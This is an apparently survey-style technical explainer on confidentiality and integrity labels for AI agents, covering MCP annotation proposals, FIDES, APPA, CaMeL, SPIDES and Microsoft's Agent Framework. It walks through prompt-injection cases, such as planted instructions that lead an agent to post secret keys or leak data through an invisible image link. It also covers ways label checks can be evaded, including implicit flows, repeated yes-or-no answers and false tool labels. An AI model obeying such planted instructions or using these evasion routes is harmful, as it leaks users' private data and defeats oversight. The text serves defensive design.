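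In Microsoft's format, a label can apply to the whole result or to any named part of it. A part without its own label inherits one from whatever contains it. A list without its own label takes on the labels of its contents, so one private item makes the whole list private. This is reasonable, because even the number of matches can reveal something. For example, a single match for "redundancy plan" shows that a plan exists. The GitHub server currently labels only whole results, so everything returned by a search across public and private repositories gets the same label.

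### SEP-1913

A format that only one company's software understands is of limited use in a protocol whose purpose is to connect any agent to any tool. SEP-1913, the draft proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, would make such labels part of the MCP standard. Its authors are Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. Morrow's summary, which appears in the discussion of a companion proposal by SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, lists five fields for results:

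- **sensitiveHint** gives the sensitivity of the data as low, medium or high.
- **privateHint** marks private data.
- **openWorldHint** marks data from outside parties.
- **maliciousActivityHint** marks signs of an attack.
- **attribution** records where the data came from.

A server could annotate each item in a mixed search result separately. The agent's requests could carry annotations too, so that private data would be labelled as private when it reached the next tool.

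Under the rules in *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), sensitivity can rise but never fall during a session, a yes-or-no hint stays true once any input has made it true, and attributions accumulate. These rules are joins in the sense of Denning's lattice. They take the maximum of the sensitivity levels, the logical "or" of the hints and the union of the sources.

However, the fields cannot express a readers label. In the example of Alex's inbox, privateHint would be true for Priya's message and for the reply, whether the reply went to Priya or Marco. A host could enforce the rule "send no private data to open-world tools", but it would need other information to decide which colleague may receive which document.

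The Model Context Protocol documentation still listed SEP-1913 as a draft in July 2026. Under the project's rules, a draft must be reviewed and accepted, and it becomes final only when the specification text, a working implementation and a conformance test are complete. A contributor, kapil8811, has offered a Python implementation in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The implementation also covers categories such as health and financial data, and the destinations of inputs and outputs, so the vocabulary may still change. The interest group that discusses the proposal also planned to discuss whether the protocol should have annotations that change between calls at all.

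The companion proposal, SEP-1862, would make a label available before the read. The client could send the server the tool's name and intended arguments, and receive annotations for that call. The assistant's host could then detect that a path leads to a private file before the tool opens it. Morrow describes a related problem with GitHub's server, where one tool handles both public and private repositories and has to request permission for private ones even if the user wants only public data.

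Under both proposals, the server still declares the labels. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy points out that a server that falsely describes its tools can just as easily put false labels on its results.

### Data without a label

Even if the proposal succeeds, many tools will return unlabelled data for years. An application can treat such data as public, secret or unknown. Suppose the assistant gets a tool called read_note from a server that attaches no labels, and one of the notes describes a planned dismissal.

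If unlabelled data counts as public, the assistant can publish the note without triggering a warning. If it counts as secret, the note is safe, but the assistant also cannot publish anything for the rest of the session after reading a harmless shopping list through the same tool. An organisation that treats unlabelled data as secret has to label most of its tools before the agent can do much work.

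Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, choose "unknown". A label in their system consists of a set of permitted readers and a level of trust. A partial label adds a list of the sources whose labels are still missing:

(established label, unresolved sources)

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the system joins the established labels and merges the two lists. "Unknown" is not a level halfway between trusted and untrusted. It marks a gap that the system must fill before any check that depends on it. In the repository assistant, this would work as follows:

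1. The assistant reads a public file. Everyone may read it, and no source is unresolved.
2. It reads a note. The established label stays the same, and the system adds the note to the list of unresolved sources.
3. It reads more files and drafts a text. No check needs the note's label yet, so the work continues.
4. It asks to publish the draft. The policy requires that everyone may read the material, so the system now needs the note's label.
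5. The system runs a *cast*, a trusted function that an administrator has registered for finding missing labels. Here it looks up the note's permissions. If everyone may read the note, publication goes ahead. If only the owner may read it, the system refuses.

The system also refuses if the lookup fails or nobody has registered a cast for notes, and it reports that it couldn't establish the label.

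Each cast has a ceiling, a limit on how permissive a label it may assign. For example, if a cast uses a language model to classify notes and an administrator sets its ceiling at "employees only", an attacker who fools the model still cannot get a note labelled public. A cast also cannot loosen restrictions that come from other sources. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that, if no cast returns an overly permissive label, every check that passes with partial labels would also have passed with all the sources labelled in advance.

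If the decision is deferred, the refusal may come at the end of a long task. By then the unlabelled text is already in the context, where it could leak through any sink that the policy doesn't cover.

A label that arrives with the result also comes too late if the tool has already sent the data out. One of the test scenarios in *APPA* includes a tool called share_legal_packet, which reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A monitor that checks only the label before the call allows it, because nothing confidential has been read yet. *APPA* therefore has each tool declare in advance what its result will add to the label. The monitor checks the call against that declaration, then checks the actual result before it enters the context. The declaration is a fixed label, so a scheme with tracked labels still needs fixed ones for tools that both read and send data.

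### Default labels for places

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language, combines fixed and tracked labels more systematically. It gives every source, every sink and the agent's working memory a default classification. Every value also has its own label, with a sensitivity level from Public to TopSecret, a set of categories such as "credentials", and a trust flag. Combined values take the join of their labels, which here also includes all their categories.

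In the paper's main example, an agent must send Alice the public parts of a private report once. The report's source is Confidential by default. A tool called Sanitize copies the approved fields into a new value, which the policy labels Public. The original report stays Confidential, and the mail sink accepts only Public data. The agent refers to stored values by identifiers instead of pasting in their text, so the checking code can look up the label of the exact value the agent is trying to send.

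An administrator could describe the repository assistant in the same way, with one place for public repositories and another for private ones. Each file would start with the default label of its place, so nobody would have to label 100 files by hand. This works only if sensitive files are kept in separate places. A shared folder that holds both press releases and payrolls would still need a label for each file, and Shivakumar and colleagues treat automatic labelling of arbitrary content as out of scope.

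APPA can detect a missing label and refuse, but a wrong label can pass its checks. In the example, if Sanitize fails to remove a confidential field, its output is still labelled Public and passes the sensitivity check. Shivakumar and colleagues state that changing a label does not remove secret content. They trust Sanitize to do what its developer claims, much as Kravchenko and colleagues trust their casts.

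A correct label may also not be enough to enforce a policy. The first version of the report policy let the agent send Alice any Public text, even text unrelated to the report. The researchers had to add a rule that the email body must come from Sanitize, which is a requirement about provenance, not sensitivity.

### Labels that no code enforces

An ordinary MCP client ignores metadata it does not recognise. Microsoft chose its format partly so that labelled servers would keep working with older clients, but those clients give the data no extra protection. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has experimental support for the labels, but even there the built-in policies cover only selected tools from the GitHub server.

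When code does read the labels, the protection depends on the rule it applies. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel checks the channel's members against the message's permitted readers only if the context is untrusted, and otherwise allows the post. This prevents a planted instruction from causing a disclosure, but it doesn't stop the model from mistakenly posting a message to people who shouldn't see it after reading only trusted data.

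Without such code, protecting the data depends on whether the model respects the label. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,182 office tasks with no attacker. In 44 of the tasks, the sensitive text included a confidentiality marker, with the role allowed to see the text and a ban on sharing it with others. After each task, the researchers switched off the agent's tools and asked it a question designed to draw out the secret.

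Seven of the ten models disclosed the secret more often in the 44 marked cases than in the other 1,138, and three disclosed it less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disclosed it in 61.4% of the marked cases and 51.5% of the others, while GPT-5.1 disclosed it in 18.2% of the marked cases and 25.7% of the others. Each marked case changes the rate by 2.3 percentage points, so the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 amounts to about four cases.

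*PrivacyPeek* concludes that confidentiality markers worsen leakage, but its comparison cannot establish this because, as its appendix explains, the marked and unmarked cases are different tasks rather than the same tasks with and without a marker. The results do show that the tested models often disclosed text that was clearly marked as confidential. The newest of these models date from autumn 2025, so current models may behave differently.

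A marker inside a document also comes too late to keep the document out of the agent's context. In another 163 tasks, the warning was visible in the file's name and properties before the agent opened the file. In one of these, an agent that only had to check a clinical trial's compliance status also opened a file named "confidential_assessment" and learned that a participant had wanted to withdraw but was persuaded to stay.

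Zhang and colleagues also tried a system prompt that listed the protected kinds of data and told the model never to expose them without authorisation. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read sensitive data it did not need in 36.5% of all the tasks, down from 48.2%, and GPT-5.1 did so in 11.8%, down from 20.6%. More than half of the unnecessary reads remained for each of the five models they tested with the prompt.

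## Tracking labels through a session and checking each tool call

To enforce labels in code, an agent needs to keep the context label up to date, work out the label of each tool call the model requests, and check that label against a rule before the tool runs. Costa and colleagues specify these steps for their "basic planner". A planner is the part of an agent that chooses the next tool call. Their full system, FIDES, uses the same labels and checks but can also hide data from the model.

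### The basic planner

The basic planner passes the whole history to the model and carries out whatever the model requests, if the policy allows it. Alongside the history it stores one context label. Each round works as follows:

1. A message arrives, either the user's request or a tool result. The planner adds it to the history and updates the label:
   new context label = old context label ⊔ message label
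2. The planner sends the history to the model. The model's output inherits the label of everything the model was sent:
   output label = context label ⊔ label of the tool descriptions
3. If the output is a tool call, the call and each of its arguments get the output label.
4. A policy check compares these labels with the rule for that tool. If the check fails, the tool does not run.
5. If the check succeeds, the tool runs, and its result gets a label too:
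   result label = call label ⊔ argument labels ⊔ labels of the data the tool read
6. The result becomes the next message, and the planner returns to step 1.

In the formal version, a failed check ends the run, but in the experiments the model received a notice of the refusal and could try something else.

The call label belongs in step 5 because whoever influenced the call also influenced the result. Suppose an outsider's text leads the model to open a particular private file. The file is trusted and confidential, (T, H), but the call is labeled (U, L), so the result is labeled (U, H). The result is untrusted, even though the file's contents are genuine, because an outsider chose which contents the model would see.

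Tool descriptions get the label (T, L) by default, so they add nothing to the join in step 2. This is safe only if the descriptions are honest. A malicious server could hide instructions in a tool's description and steer the model while the context label remained "trusted".

### Trusted action and permitted flow

Costa and colleagues propose two policies for step 4. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to FIDES, calls them trusted action and permitted flow.

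Trusted action applies to consequential tools, such as one that transfers money. It allows a call only if nothing untrusted could have influenced it:

integrity of (call label ⊔ argument labels) = T

The policy can also check only the arguments that matter. For example, a developer might require a trusted recipient for a message but allow the text to come from a web search. In the basic planner this makes no difference, because the call and all its arguments have the same label.

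Permitted flow applies to tools that send data out. It allows a call only if everyone who will receive the data may read it:

recipients ⊆ permitted readers of the argument

With only two levels of confidentiality, this means that text sent to a public destination must have the label L.

Trusted action by itself prevents planted instructions from triggering a consequential call, but it doesn't prevent the model's own mistakes. If only trusted people could write to the calendar, the calendar agent's email telling colleagues about a medical appointment would pass the check, but permitted flow would block it. Permitted flow by itself, however, would allow a planted instruction to make the agent replace a public document with false information, because the change discloses no private data. Costa and colleagues note that permitted flow limits what an attack can achieve but doesn't prevent the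 attack.

A developer can require both policies or accept either. Kolluri and colleagues accept either for tools that send data out. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that operate a web browser, does the same. When the context is untrusted, the agent may send private data only to its permitted readers. When the context is trusted, it may also send the data to others, because no outsider prompted the release. Security researchers call this robust declassification, where declassification means a deliberate, authorised loosening of a confidentiality label.

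Costa and colleagues argue that releases from a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional. This is the weakest part of their argument, because their own threat model includes models that misread the user's wishes when all the data is trustworthy. The "either" rule does not protect against leaks caused by such misreadings. An organisation that worries about accidents as well as attackers should require permitted flow for every release, although this will block more work.

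### Fixed rules for the sinks

Tracked labels describe the data, but someone still has to decide in advance what each tool may do with it. Kolluri and colleagues write a tool's policy as a set of limits, one for the call and one for each argument, that stay fixed while the labels change during the session. A call passes if every label is at or below its limit in the lattice.

A browser agent shows how much work these fixed rules involve. The same clicking tool can follow a link or delete an account, so a single rule for all clicks would be too strict or too loose. SPIDES uses a list of websites whose operators the user trusts, and sets its rules by action and destination:

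| Browser action | Rule in SPIDES |
|---|---|
| Reading the current page | Always allow |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting a form on a trusted site | Trusted action |
| The same actions on any other site | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Filling in a form without submitting it | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Running arbitrary code | Always block |

The rule is stricter for trusted sites because SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only on those sites, where a click may use the account's authority. If the user leaves their bank off the trusted list, SPIDES treats the account data as public and a money transfer as ordinary sending of data. Labels on the bank's pages cannot correct this mistake, because SPIDES ignores labels from unlisted sites.

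A fixed rule can still use current information. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams looks up a channel's members on each call, so the list of recipients is up to date.

Fixed-label and tracked-label schemes can therefore use the same rules for sinks. In both, write_public_file is a public destination that should receive only public data. They differ on what label a result from read_file should get and how long that label should restrict the session.

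Some sinks are not tool calls. Costa and colleagues run their check just before each tool call and treat the final answer to the user as harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which this assumption would have failed. Planted instructions made the app display an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data, and loading the image sent the data to the attacker. Costa and colleagues suggest that applications like this check every action the planner takes, including its final answer. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels.

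### Tasks A, B and C with tracked labels

Suppose a wrapper labels each file that the repository assistant reads. A public file that only the owner can edit is (T, L), a public file that outsiders can edit is (U, L), and a private file is (T, H). The context starts at (T, L).

In Task A, the assistant reads one of the owner's public files, and the context stays at (T, L). In Task B, the private file raises it to (T, H), and reading a public file afterwards does not lower it. In Task C, the outsider's text makes it (U, L), and the private file then makes it (U, H). The decision about publishing depends on the rule for write_public_file:

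| Rule | Task A: (T, L) | Task B: (T, H) | Task C: (U, H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted flow | Allow | Block | Block |
| Trusted action | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Both | Allow | Block | Block |
| Either | Allow | Allow | Block |

Of the two policies, only permitted flow protects the private files from both attacks and mistakes. It allows Task A, which a fixed "high" label on read_file would stop, and it blocks the leak in Task C. Because of label creep, it also blocks Task B, even though the public fix contains nothing private. The private file is still in the context, and the label cannot show that the model didn't use it.

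Trusted action allows Task B, but it would also allow a version in which the model accidentally copies a private line into the public fix. Its result also depends heavily on the integrity labels. GitHub's server labels every public file "untrusted". With those labels, Task B's context becomes (U, H) and fails all four rules. Task A's context becomes (U, L) and fails trusted action, even though no outsider has touched the file.

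For permitted flow, tracking gives the same results as fixed labels on separate tools for public and private files. If an organisation's data divides neatly into two kinds, tracking removes the need to split the tool but does not let the agent do more. Tracking has a clearer advantage when one search returns files with different permissions, or when the rule depends on which colleagues may read each document.

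### How quickly labels creep

If the assistant opens files at random, each file has a one in ten chance of being private. With tracking, the chance that it can still publish after n reads is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% after five reads and 35% after ten. With a fixed "high" label, the chance is zero after the first read. Tracking delays the point at which the assistant can no longer publish, but it helps less in longer sessions.

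The order of the tasks also matters. Permitted flow, unlike SAMOS, allows both if the owner asks for the public fix before the private question, because the context is still public when the fix is published. Kolluri and colleagues use this by telling the model its context label and each tool's rule, so that it can plan around the restrictions. Code outside the model still enforces the rules, so a poor plan wastes time but doesn't weaken the protection.

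Label creep also affects ordinary office work. In one test task that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote for APPA, the user asks an agent to confirm that an employee's HR record is on file, log that this is done, and send the whole company a routine update whose exact wording the user has supplied. The update doesn't need to include anything from the HR record, but if the agent reads the record first in the same context, the permitted readers shrink to those who may see the record, and the company-wide email fails the tool-call check.

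With readers labels, the restrictions can tighten in several steps. Each step removes at least one reader or lowers the level of trust, so Kravchenko and colleagues can prove a limit on the number of steps:

maximum number of steps = number of readers + number of trust levels − 1

For five readers and two trust levels, the limit is six. A single document can remove most of the readers at once. Kravchenko and colleagues also prove that once the check has refused a release, reading more will not make it pass, because a join never loosens a label. An agent that responds to a refusal by looking for more information may therefore make its label more restrictive.

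Unnecessary reads also lower integrity. In one test of FIDES, the user had named the Slack channel to use, but the model listed the channels anyway. The list was untrusted, so reading it made the context untrusted.

### Explicit secrecy and what it leaves out

The formal guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove for label tracking is called explicit secrecy. Let *d* stand for all the data the agent's tools can reach, and let *g* be the combined effect of a run's tool calls on that data. Two versions of the data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, are equivalent to an outsider if their public parts are the same, written *d*₁ =L *d*₂. Their private parts may differ. Explicit secrecy requires that

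if *d*₁ =L *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =L *g*(*d*₂).

If you repeat the same tool calls with different private data, the resulting public data must be the same. A tool that copies a private file into a public repository fails this test, because changing the private file would change the public copy.

The formal condition repeats each call with the arguments exactly as the model wrote them, so it does not rule out leaks through text that passes through the model. If the model has copied a salary from its context into a public message, the repeated call sends the same salary whatever the payroll now contains, and the condition holds despite the leak. The permitted flow check does stop this leak, because the label rule gives the argument the label of the whole context.

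Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover implicit flows, in which the agent reveals something by its choice of action. Suppose the assistant has a third tool, rebuild_site, which takes no arguments and rebuilds a public website from public files. The owner tells the assistant to rebuild the site if a private contract has been signed. The assistant reads that the contract is signed and calls the tool. Repeating the call with an unsigned contract would produce the same website, so explicit secrecy holds, and permitted flow has no argument to check. But anyone who knows the instruction and notices the rebuild learns that the contract has been signed.

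That choice reveals one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Eight such choices can produce 2⁸ = 256 patterns, enough to reveal one character of a password. An attacker could plant instructions that encode a secret this way, though trusted action would stop this attack if the developer had listed rebuild_site as consequential. Explicit secrecy does not cover timing or the size of network messages either.

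A stronger property, non-interference, would rule out implicit flows. It requires the public outcome to be the same whatever the private data contains, even if that data affects which tools the agent calls. Enforcing it would prevent the calendar agent from doing its job. If the agent moves a work meeting because of a private appointment, colleagues can see a change that would not have happened without the appointment. This violates non-interference even if the agent's email mentions only the new time.

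Costa and colleagues say that enforcing non-interference would essentially mean banning any tool that may write public data once a tool that may read private data has run. Since read_file may open a private file, this rule, taken literally, would stop the assistant from publishing after its first read. Task A would fail, as it does with a fixed "high" label. Explicit secrecy allows far more useful work, but private information can leak through the agent's choices.

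The proof assumes that the model is deterministic, so it always gives the same output for the same input. In practice, the protection also depends on the code around the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that the components that must be trustworthy include the labels and the code that propagates and enforces them. The check must cover every relevant action, and the model must not be able to change its own label.

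### Tools that read and send in one call

A tool such as share_legal_packet, which reads a confidential ledger and emails it in the same call, can leak data between steps 4 and 5 of the basic planner, because the planner joins the ledger's label with the others only after the tool has run. The general check would miss this leak, though a developer could write a special policy for such a tool.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove this with an example. A simplified version has two groups of readers, internal and external. Before the call, both groups may read everything in the context. Only internal readers may read the ledger, and the email would go to an external address.

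A check of the label before the call finds that

{external} ⊆ {internal, external},

and allows the call. APPA first combines the current label with the one that the tool's developer has declared for its result:

{internal, external} ∩ {internal} = {internal}.

The external recipient is not in this set, so APPA refuses the call before the tool reads or sends anything.

APPA's second check, on the actual result, protects later calls if the result is more sensitive than the developer declared. It can't recall an email that the tool has already sent, so protecting that email depends entirely on the declaration being accurate.

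A cautious declaration can be too restrictive. If the assistant had a tool that could email any of the 100 files, the developer would have to declare its result private, and APPA would block sending even the public files to outsiders. The fixed label on read_file has the same problem, which labels for individual calls, as in SEP-1862, would avoid.

The advance check also gives the agent some warning of label creep. If a call would tighten the context label, APPA does not run it until the agent explicitly accepts the restriction. In one of the paper's examples, fetching a customer's support ticket would limit the context to internal readers, so the agent could no longer file a public GitHub issue from that context. With the warning, the agent can file the issue first, if the issue doesn't depend on the ticket.

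### Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft has built these ideas into Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents. The documentation describes the feature, also called FIDES, as experimental and available only in Python. One of its two main components tracks labels after each tool call, and the other checks the context label before the next tool runs.

The integrity labels are "trusted" and "untrusted". The confidentiality labels, from least to most restrictive, are "public", "private" and "user_identity", which covers personal data and passwords. The framework combines labels of each kind with a join.

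Developers can label each item in a result, which Microsoft recommends, or declare one integrity label for everything a tool returns. If they do neither, a result can inherit the combined label of the tool's inputs. A tool-wide label replaces the inherited integrity label, so it suits tools that fetch data better than tools that transform it. For example, if a developer declared a translation tool "trusted", the translation of a stranger's text could count as trusted.

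The developer can restrict a sink tool with two settings. Setting accepts_untrusted to false blocks the tool in an untrusted context, which corresponds to trusted action. The max_allowed_confidentiality setting sets the highest confidentiality level at which the tool may run, a simple form of permitted flow.

Microsoft illustrates the settings with an agent that sorts GitHub issues:

1. The agent reads a public issue containing planted instructions. The context becomes untrusted and public.
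2. The model follows the instructions and reads a file of secret keys. The framework allows this, and the context becomes untrusted and private.
3. The model tries to post the keys as a public comment. The comment tool accepts nothing above "public", so the framework refuses the call or asks a person to approve it.
4. If the model tries to change a file instead, the framework stops it because the file-writing tool doesn't accept an untrusted context.

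The comment tool in this example has a confidentiality limit but no integrity rule, so under the documented settings, a planted instruction that doesn't involve private files could still make the agent post a false or abusive comment. A developer who is concerned about this can set accepts_untrusted to false for the comment tool as well, but the agent would then need approval to comment on any issue it had read, which would remove much of the benefit of automation.

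Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the feature in May, warned that the framework would treat a tool without labels as trusted and public. The documentation now gives the default for unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed, meaning that a missing label leads to more restriction. That is true of integrity, but if a developer forgot to label a payroll tool, the framework would still treat the payroll data as public. Developers can raise the default confidentiality to "private" if they accept more needless blocking.

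Like the fields in SEP-1913, the three confidentiality levels can't express a readers label. Microsoft's separate gateway for MCP servers can represent individual readers.

A developer can turn enforcement off and let the framework track labels without blocking calls. Microsoft suggests using the audit log from such a trial to see which calls the rules would have stopped. This is an easy way for an organisation to measure label creep in its own work before enforcing the rules.

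With a limit of "public" on the repository assistant's write_public_file tool, the framework allows Task A and blocks Tasks B and C, just as permitted flow does. By default, the framework also hides untrusted results from the main model, but the private file in Task B is trusted, so its text still enters the context. The framework therefore blocks the harmless fix in Task B unless the developer has chosen to ask for approval and the owner agrees.

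## Hiding restricted data from the planning model

Task B fails under permitted flow because the text of the private file enters the planner's context. The planner doesn't need to read that text to send the owner an answer, which the owner is allowed to see. If the application keeps the text outside the context and gives the planner only a name for it, the context label does not rise and the assistant can still publish afterwards.

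### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023) proposed this arrangement in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* as a defence against prompt injection. It has two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model is the planner, which receives the user's request and chooses the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller runs the tools, stores their results as variables and gives the planner only the variables' names.

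A request to summarise the latest email works like this:

1. The planner asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
3. The planner asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller puts the text on the user's screen.

Instructions planted in the email reach only the quarantined model, which cannot call tools. They can still corrupt the summary or appear in it, so the summary must also be hidden from the planner. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then show the planner the output after checking that it is one of those categories.

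Willison meant to hide untrusted text from the planner, but the method also works for confidential text, because a planner that has never read a salary cannot copy it into a message. The planner could still attach the wrong variable to a public message, and the variables in this design carry no labels that would reveal the mistake. Willison calls his solution "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and passing raw text to the planner even once undoes the protection.

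### CaMeL

Isolating the planner does not stop an attacker from changing the data it handles. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) gives an example, which Willison recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. If an attacker has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

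CaMeL, the system in the DeepMind paper, adds tracked labels to the hidden values. Its planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python before any tool runs. For a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder, the program would

1. fetch the email and store it as "email",
2. have the quarantined model extract an address from "email" and store it as "address", and
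3. call send_email with "address" as the recipient.

A custom interpreter runs the program. Every value carries CaMeL's labels, called capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "Readers" lists who may read it. When the interpreter computes one value from another, it passes the capabilities on, so "address" inherits the untrusted source of "email". Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments' capabilities. If the policy for send_email requires a trusted recipient, the user must approve the reminder.

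These labels are much more precise than a context label, because the program shows which values go into each result. If the program reads a payroll and a press release but publishes only the press release, the payroll's label doesn't affect the publication. But the quarantined model is still a language model, so its output has to inherit the labels of everything it was given.

CaMeL also hides tool results from the company that runs the planner's model. A smaller model on the user's computer could serve as the quarantined model that reads them.

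### Selective variables in FIDES

CaMeL's planner finishes its program without seeing any results. FIDES, the full system from Costa and colleagues, chooses one call at a time and shows the planner whatever is safe to show. It hides a value *v* only if adding it would raise the context label:

hide *v* if label(*v*) ⋢ context label,

where ⋢ means "is not at or below" in the lattice. FIDES applies this test to the whole result first and then, if the result passes, to each of its parts. An email's trusted date can therefore appear as text while a variable replaces its untrusted body.

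When the context is labelled (T, L), a private file labelled (T, H) is hidden in a variable. If the context is already at (T, H), the same file enters it as text because it cannot raise the label any further. Public text from an outsider, labelled (U, L), stays hidden in both cases because it would make the context untrusted.

When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, FIDES inserts the stored value, which keeps its own label. FIDES can therefore choose the recipient in a trusted context and pass an untrusted web page as the message. This makes a rule that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text useful in FIDES, though not in the basic planner.

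The planner has two tools for working with hidden values. The query_llm tool sends a question about a variable to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable. The inspect tool copies a variable's content into the planner's context, which raises the context label as if FIDES had never hidden the content.

### Three kinds of task

How much a planner can do with hidden data depends on whether the data affects which steps it should take. Costa and colleagues define this formally. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the agent's tools hold the data *d*. The task is data independent if

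⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible *d*,

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data contains. They divide the data-independent tasks by whether a model has to process the hidden text, which gives three kinds of task:

- **Fixed steps.** The user asks the agent to send the top three emails to a colleague on Slack. The planner reads the emails into a variable and sends the variable.
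- **Fixed steps with a quarantined model.** The user wants to send a summary instead. The planner has the quarantined model summarise the variable and sends the result, which is also a variable.
- **Steps that depend on the data.** The user asks the agent to create a calendar event if one of the emails requests a meeting. A mailbox with a request needs a call that a mailbox without one does not.

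For the calendar task, FIDES first has the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question. The planner inspects only that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

| Design | Fixed steps | Fixed steps with a quarantined model | Steps that depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables alone | Yes | No | No |
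| Dual LLM | Yes | Yes | If a fixed category is enough to decide |
| CaMeL | Yes | Yes | If the program already covers each case |
| FIDES | Yes | Yes | If a short answer is enough, or the next tool accepts a higher context label |

Steps that depend on the data are difficult because the planner needs some information from the hidden text, and that information could carry an attacker's influence or part of a secret. For the calendar, one yes or no is enough. But if a user asks the agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, the instructions are in the list itself, and no short set of allowed answers covers everything a person might write there. Several banking tasks in the FIDES tests had this problem because the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions. The policy blocked the payments, as Costa and colleagues intended.

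They also classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, which tests agents on simulated office, travel, banking and Slack work. Their percentages work out to 26 tasks with fixed steps, 51 that also need a quarantined model and 20 whose steps depend on the data. The last group makes up 5% of the office tasks but more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, so the benefit of hiding data depends heavily on the agent's job.

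### Typed outputs and their capacity

The yes-or-no answer in the calendar task is a typed output, meaning that its form is fixed in advance. Constrained decoding can enforce this form by preventing the model from producing output in any other format. FIDES adds the type to the label, so a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted public data has the label ((U, L), bool). A policy may allow this answer but block free text from the same source.

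A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂(*k*) bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a score from 0 to 10 at most log₂(11) ≈ 3.5 bits. In *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents that extend their own software, a quarantined reader examines a bug report and returns one of three words. This limits the report's influence to log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 bits per call, as long as the call's timing and failures reveal nothing more. If the planner can also observe a failure, there are four outcomes and the limit is two bits.

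These limits apply to each answer separately, so several answers together can reveal more than one. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 values, enough to find any whole-dollar salary below about a million by repeatedly asking whether it is above the midpoint of the remaining range. The type label does not track the number of answers, because bool ⊔ bool = bool, so twenty answers have the same label as one. A developer who treats short answers as harmless also needs to count them across the session.

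Which data types can safely pass to the planner depends on the threat. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. Its bug-fixing agent receives details such as a file name, a line number and a type of bug instead of the bug report. This is reasonable against prompt injection, since a number is not an instruction, but much weaker for confidentiality. A salary is an integer, and a long enough integer can encode an entire file, so a scheme that protects secrets must also limit the range of values.

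A bounded answer may also be wrong. In another design by Jacob and colleagues, a shopping agent's quarantined model reads each product review and rates its support for the product from 0 to 10. A planted instruction cannot reach the planner through that number, but it might cause the quarantined model to return 10 for a bad product. Their threat model excludes misleading inputs.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *The LLMbda Calculus* that the FIDES exception for short answers is hard to audit, because one cannot tell from a given run whether a value that passed was released intentionally or leaked. The FIDES experiments also provide no evidence for the exception, since Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner they tested.

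Fixed forms can be too narrow for exploratory work such as debugging, where nobody knows in advance what the planner will need. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows short hints in free text. One agent reads the untrusted material and sends hints to a second agent, which has the powerful tools. The design relies on the paper's observation that successful attacks on the strongest current models tend to need long instructions, which may not remain true. It also includes a detector that blocks suspicious hints. A length limit does little to protect secrets, because 100 lowercase letters and spaces can carry about 475 bits, far more than a typical password.

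### APPA's child branches

A quarantined model only processes what it is given, but some questions require an agent to open one file, find a reference and open another. APPA, the system from Kravchenko and colleagues, handles these with a child branch, a temporary copy of the agent that can use tools:

1. The parent agent fixes the form of the return value before the child reads anything.
2. The child starts with a copy of the parent's conversation and the same context label.
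3. The child reads the restricted data. Its own label becomes stricter, while the parent's does not change.
4. Code outside the model checks that the return value has the agreed form, passes it to the parent and discards the child's conversation.

The form can include yes-or-no values, numbers within a range, choices from a closed list, and limited lists or records of these. It cannot include free text or numbers without a set range. In the paper's example, a support agent opens a branch to read an issue tracker that anyone can write to, and receives only a ticket number, a severity and the name of a component.

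A branch has to inherit its parent's label. Otherwise, an agent that had already read a private file could open a branch and treat the copied conversation as public. The agent must therefore open the branch before the restricted read, because branching afterwards doesn't lower the context's label. Discarding a branch doesn't undo its actions, so the normal checks have to apply to every call it makes.

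Checking the form does not loosen the label. A "yes" drawn from a private file is still private, and if the parent accepts it,

new parent label = old parent label ⊔ label of the returned value.

Only an administrator's rule can give the answer a less restrictive label. The same applies to its integrity label, since a hijacked child agent can return a false answer in the correct form.

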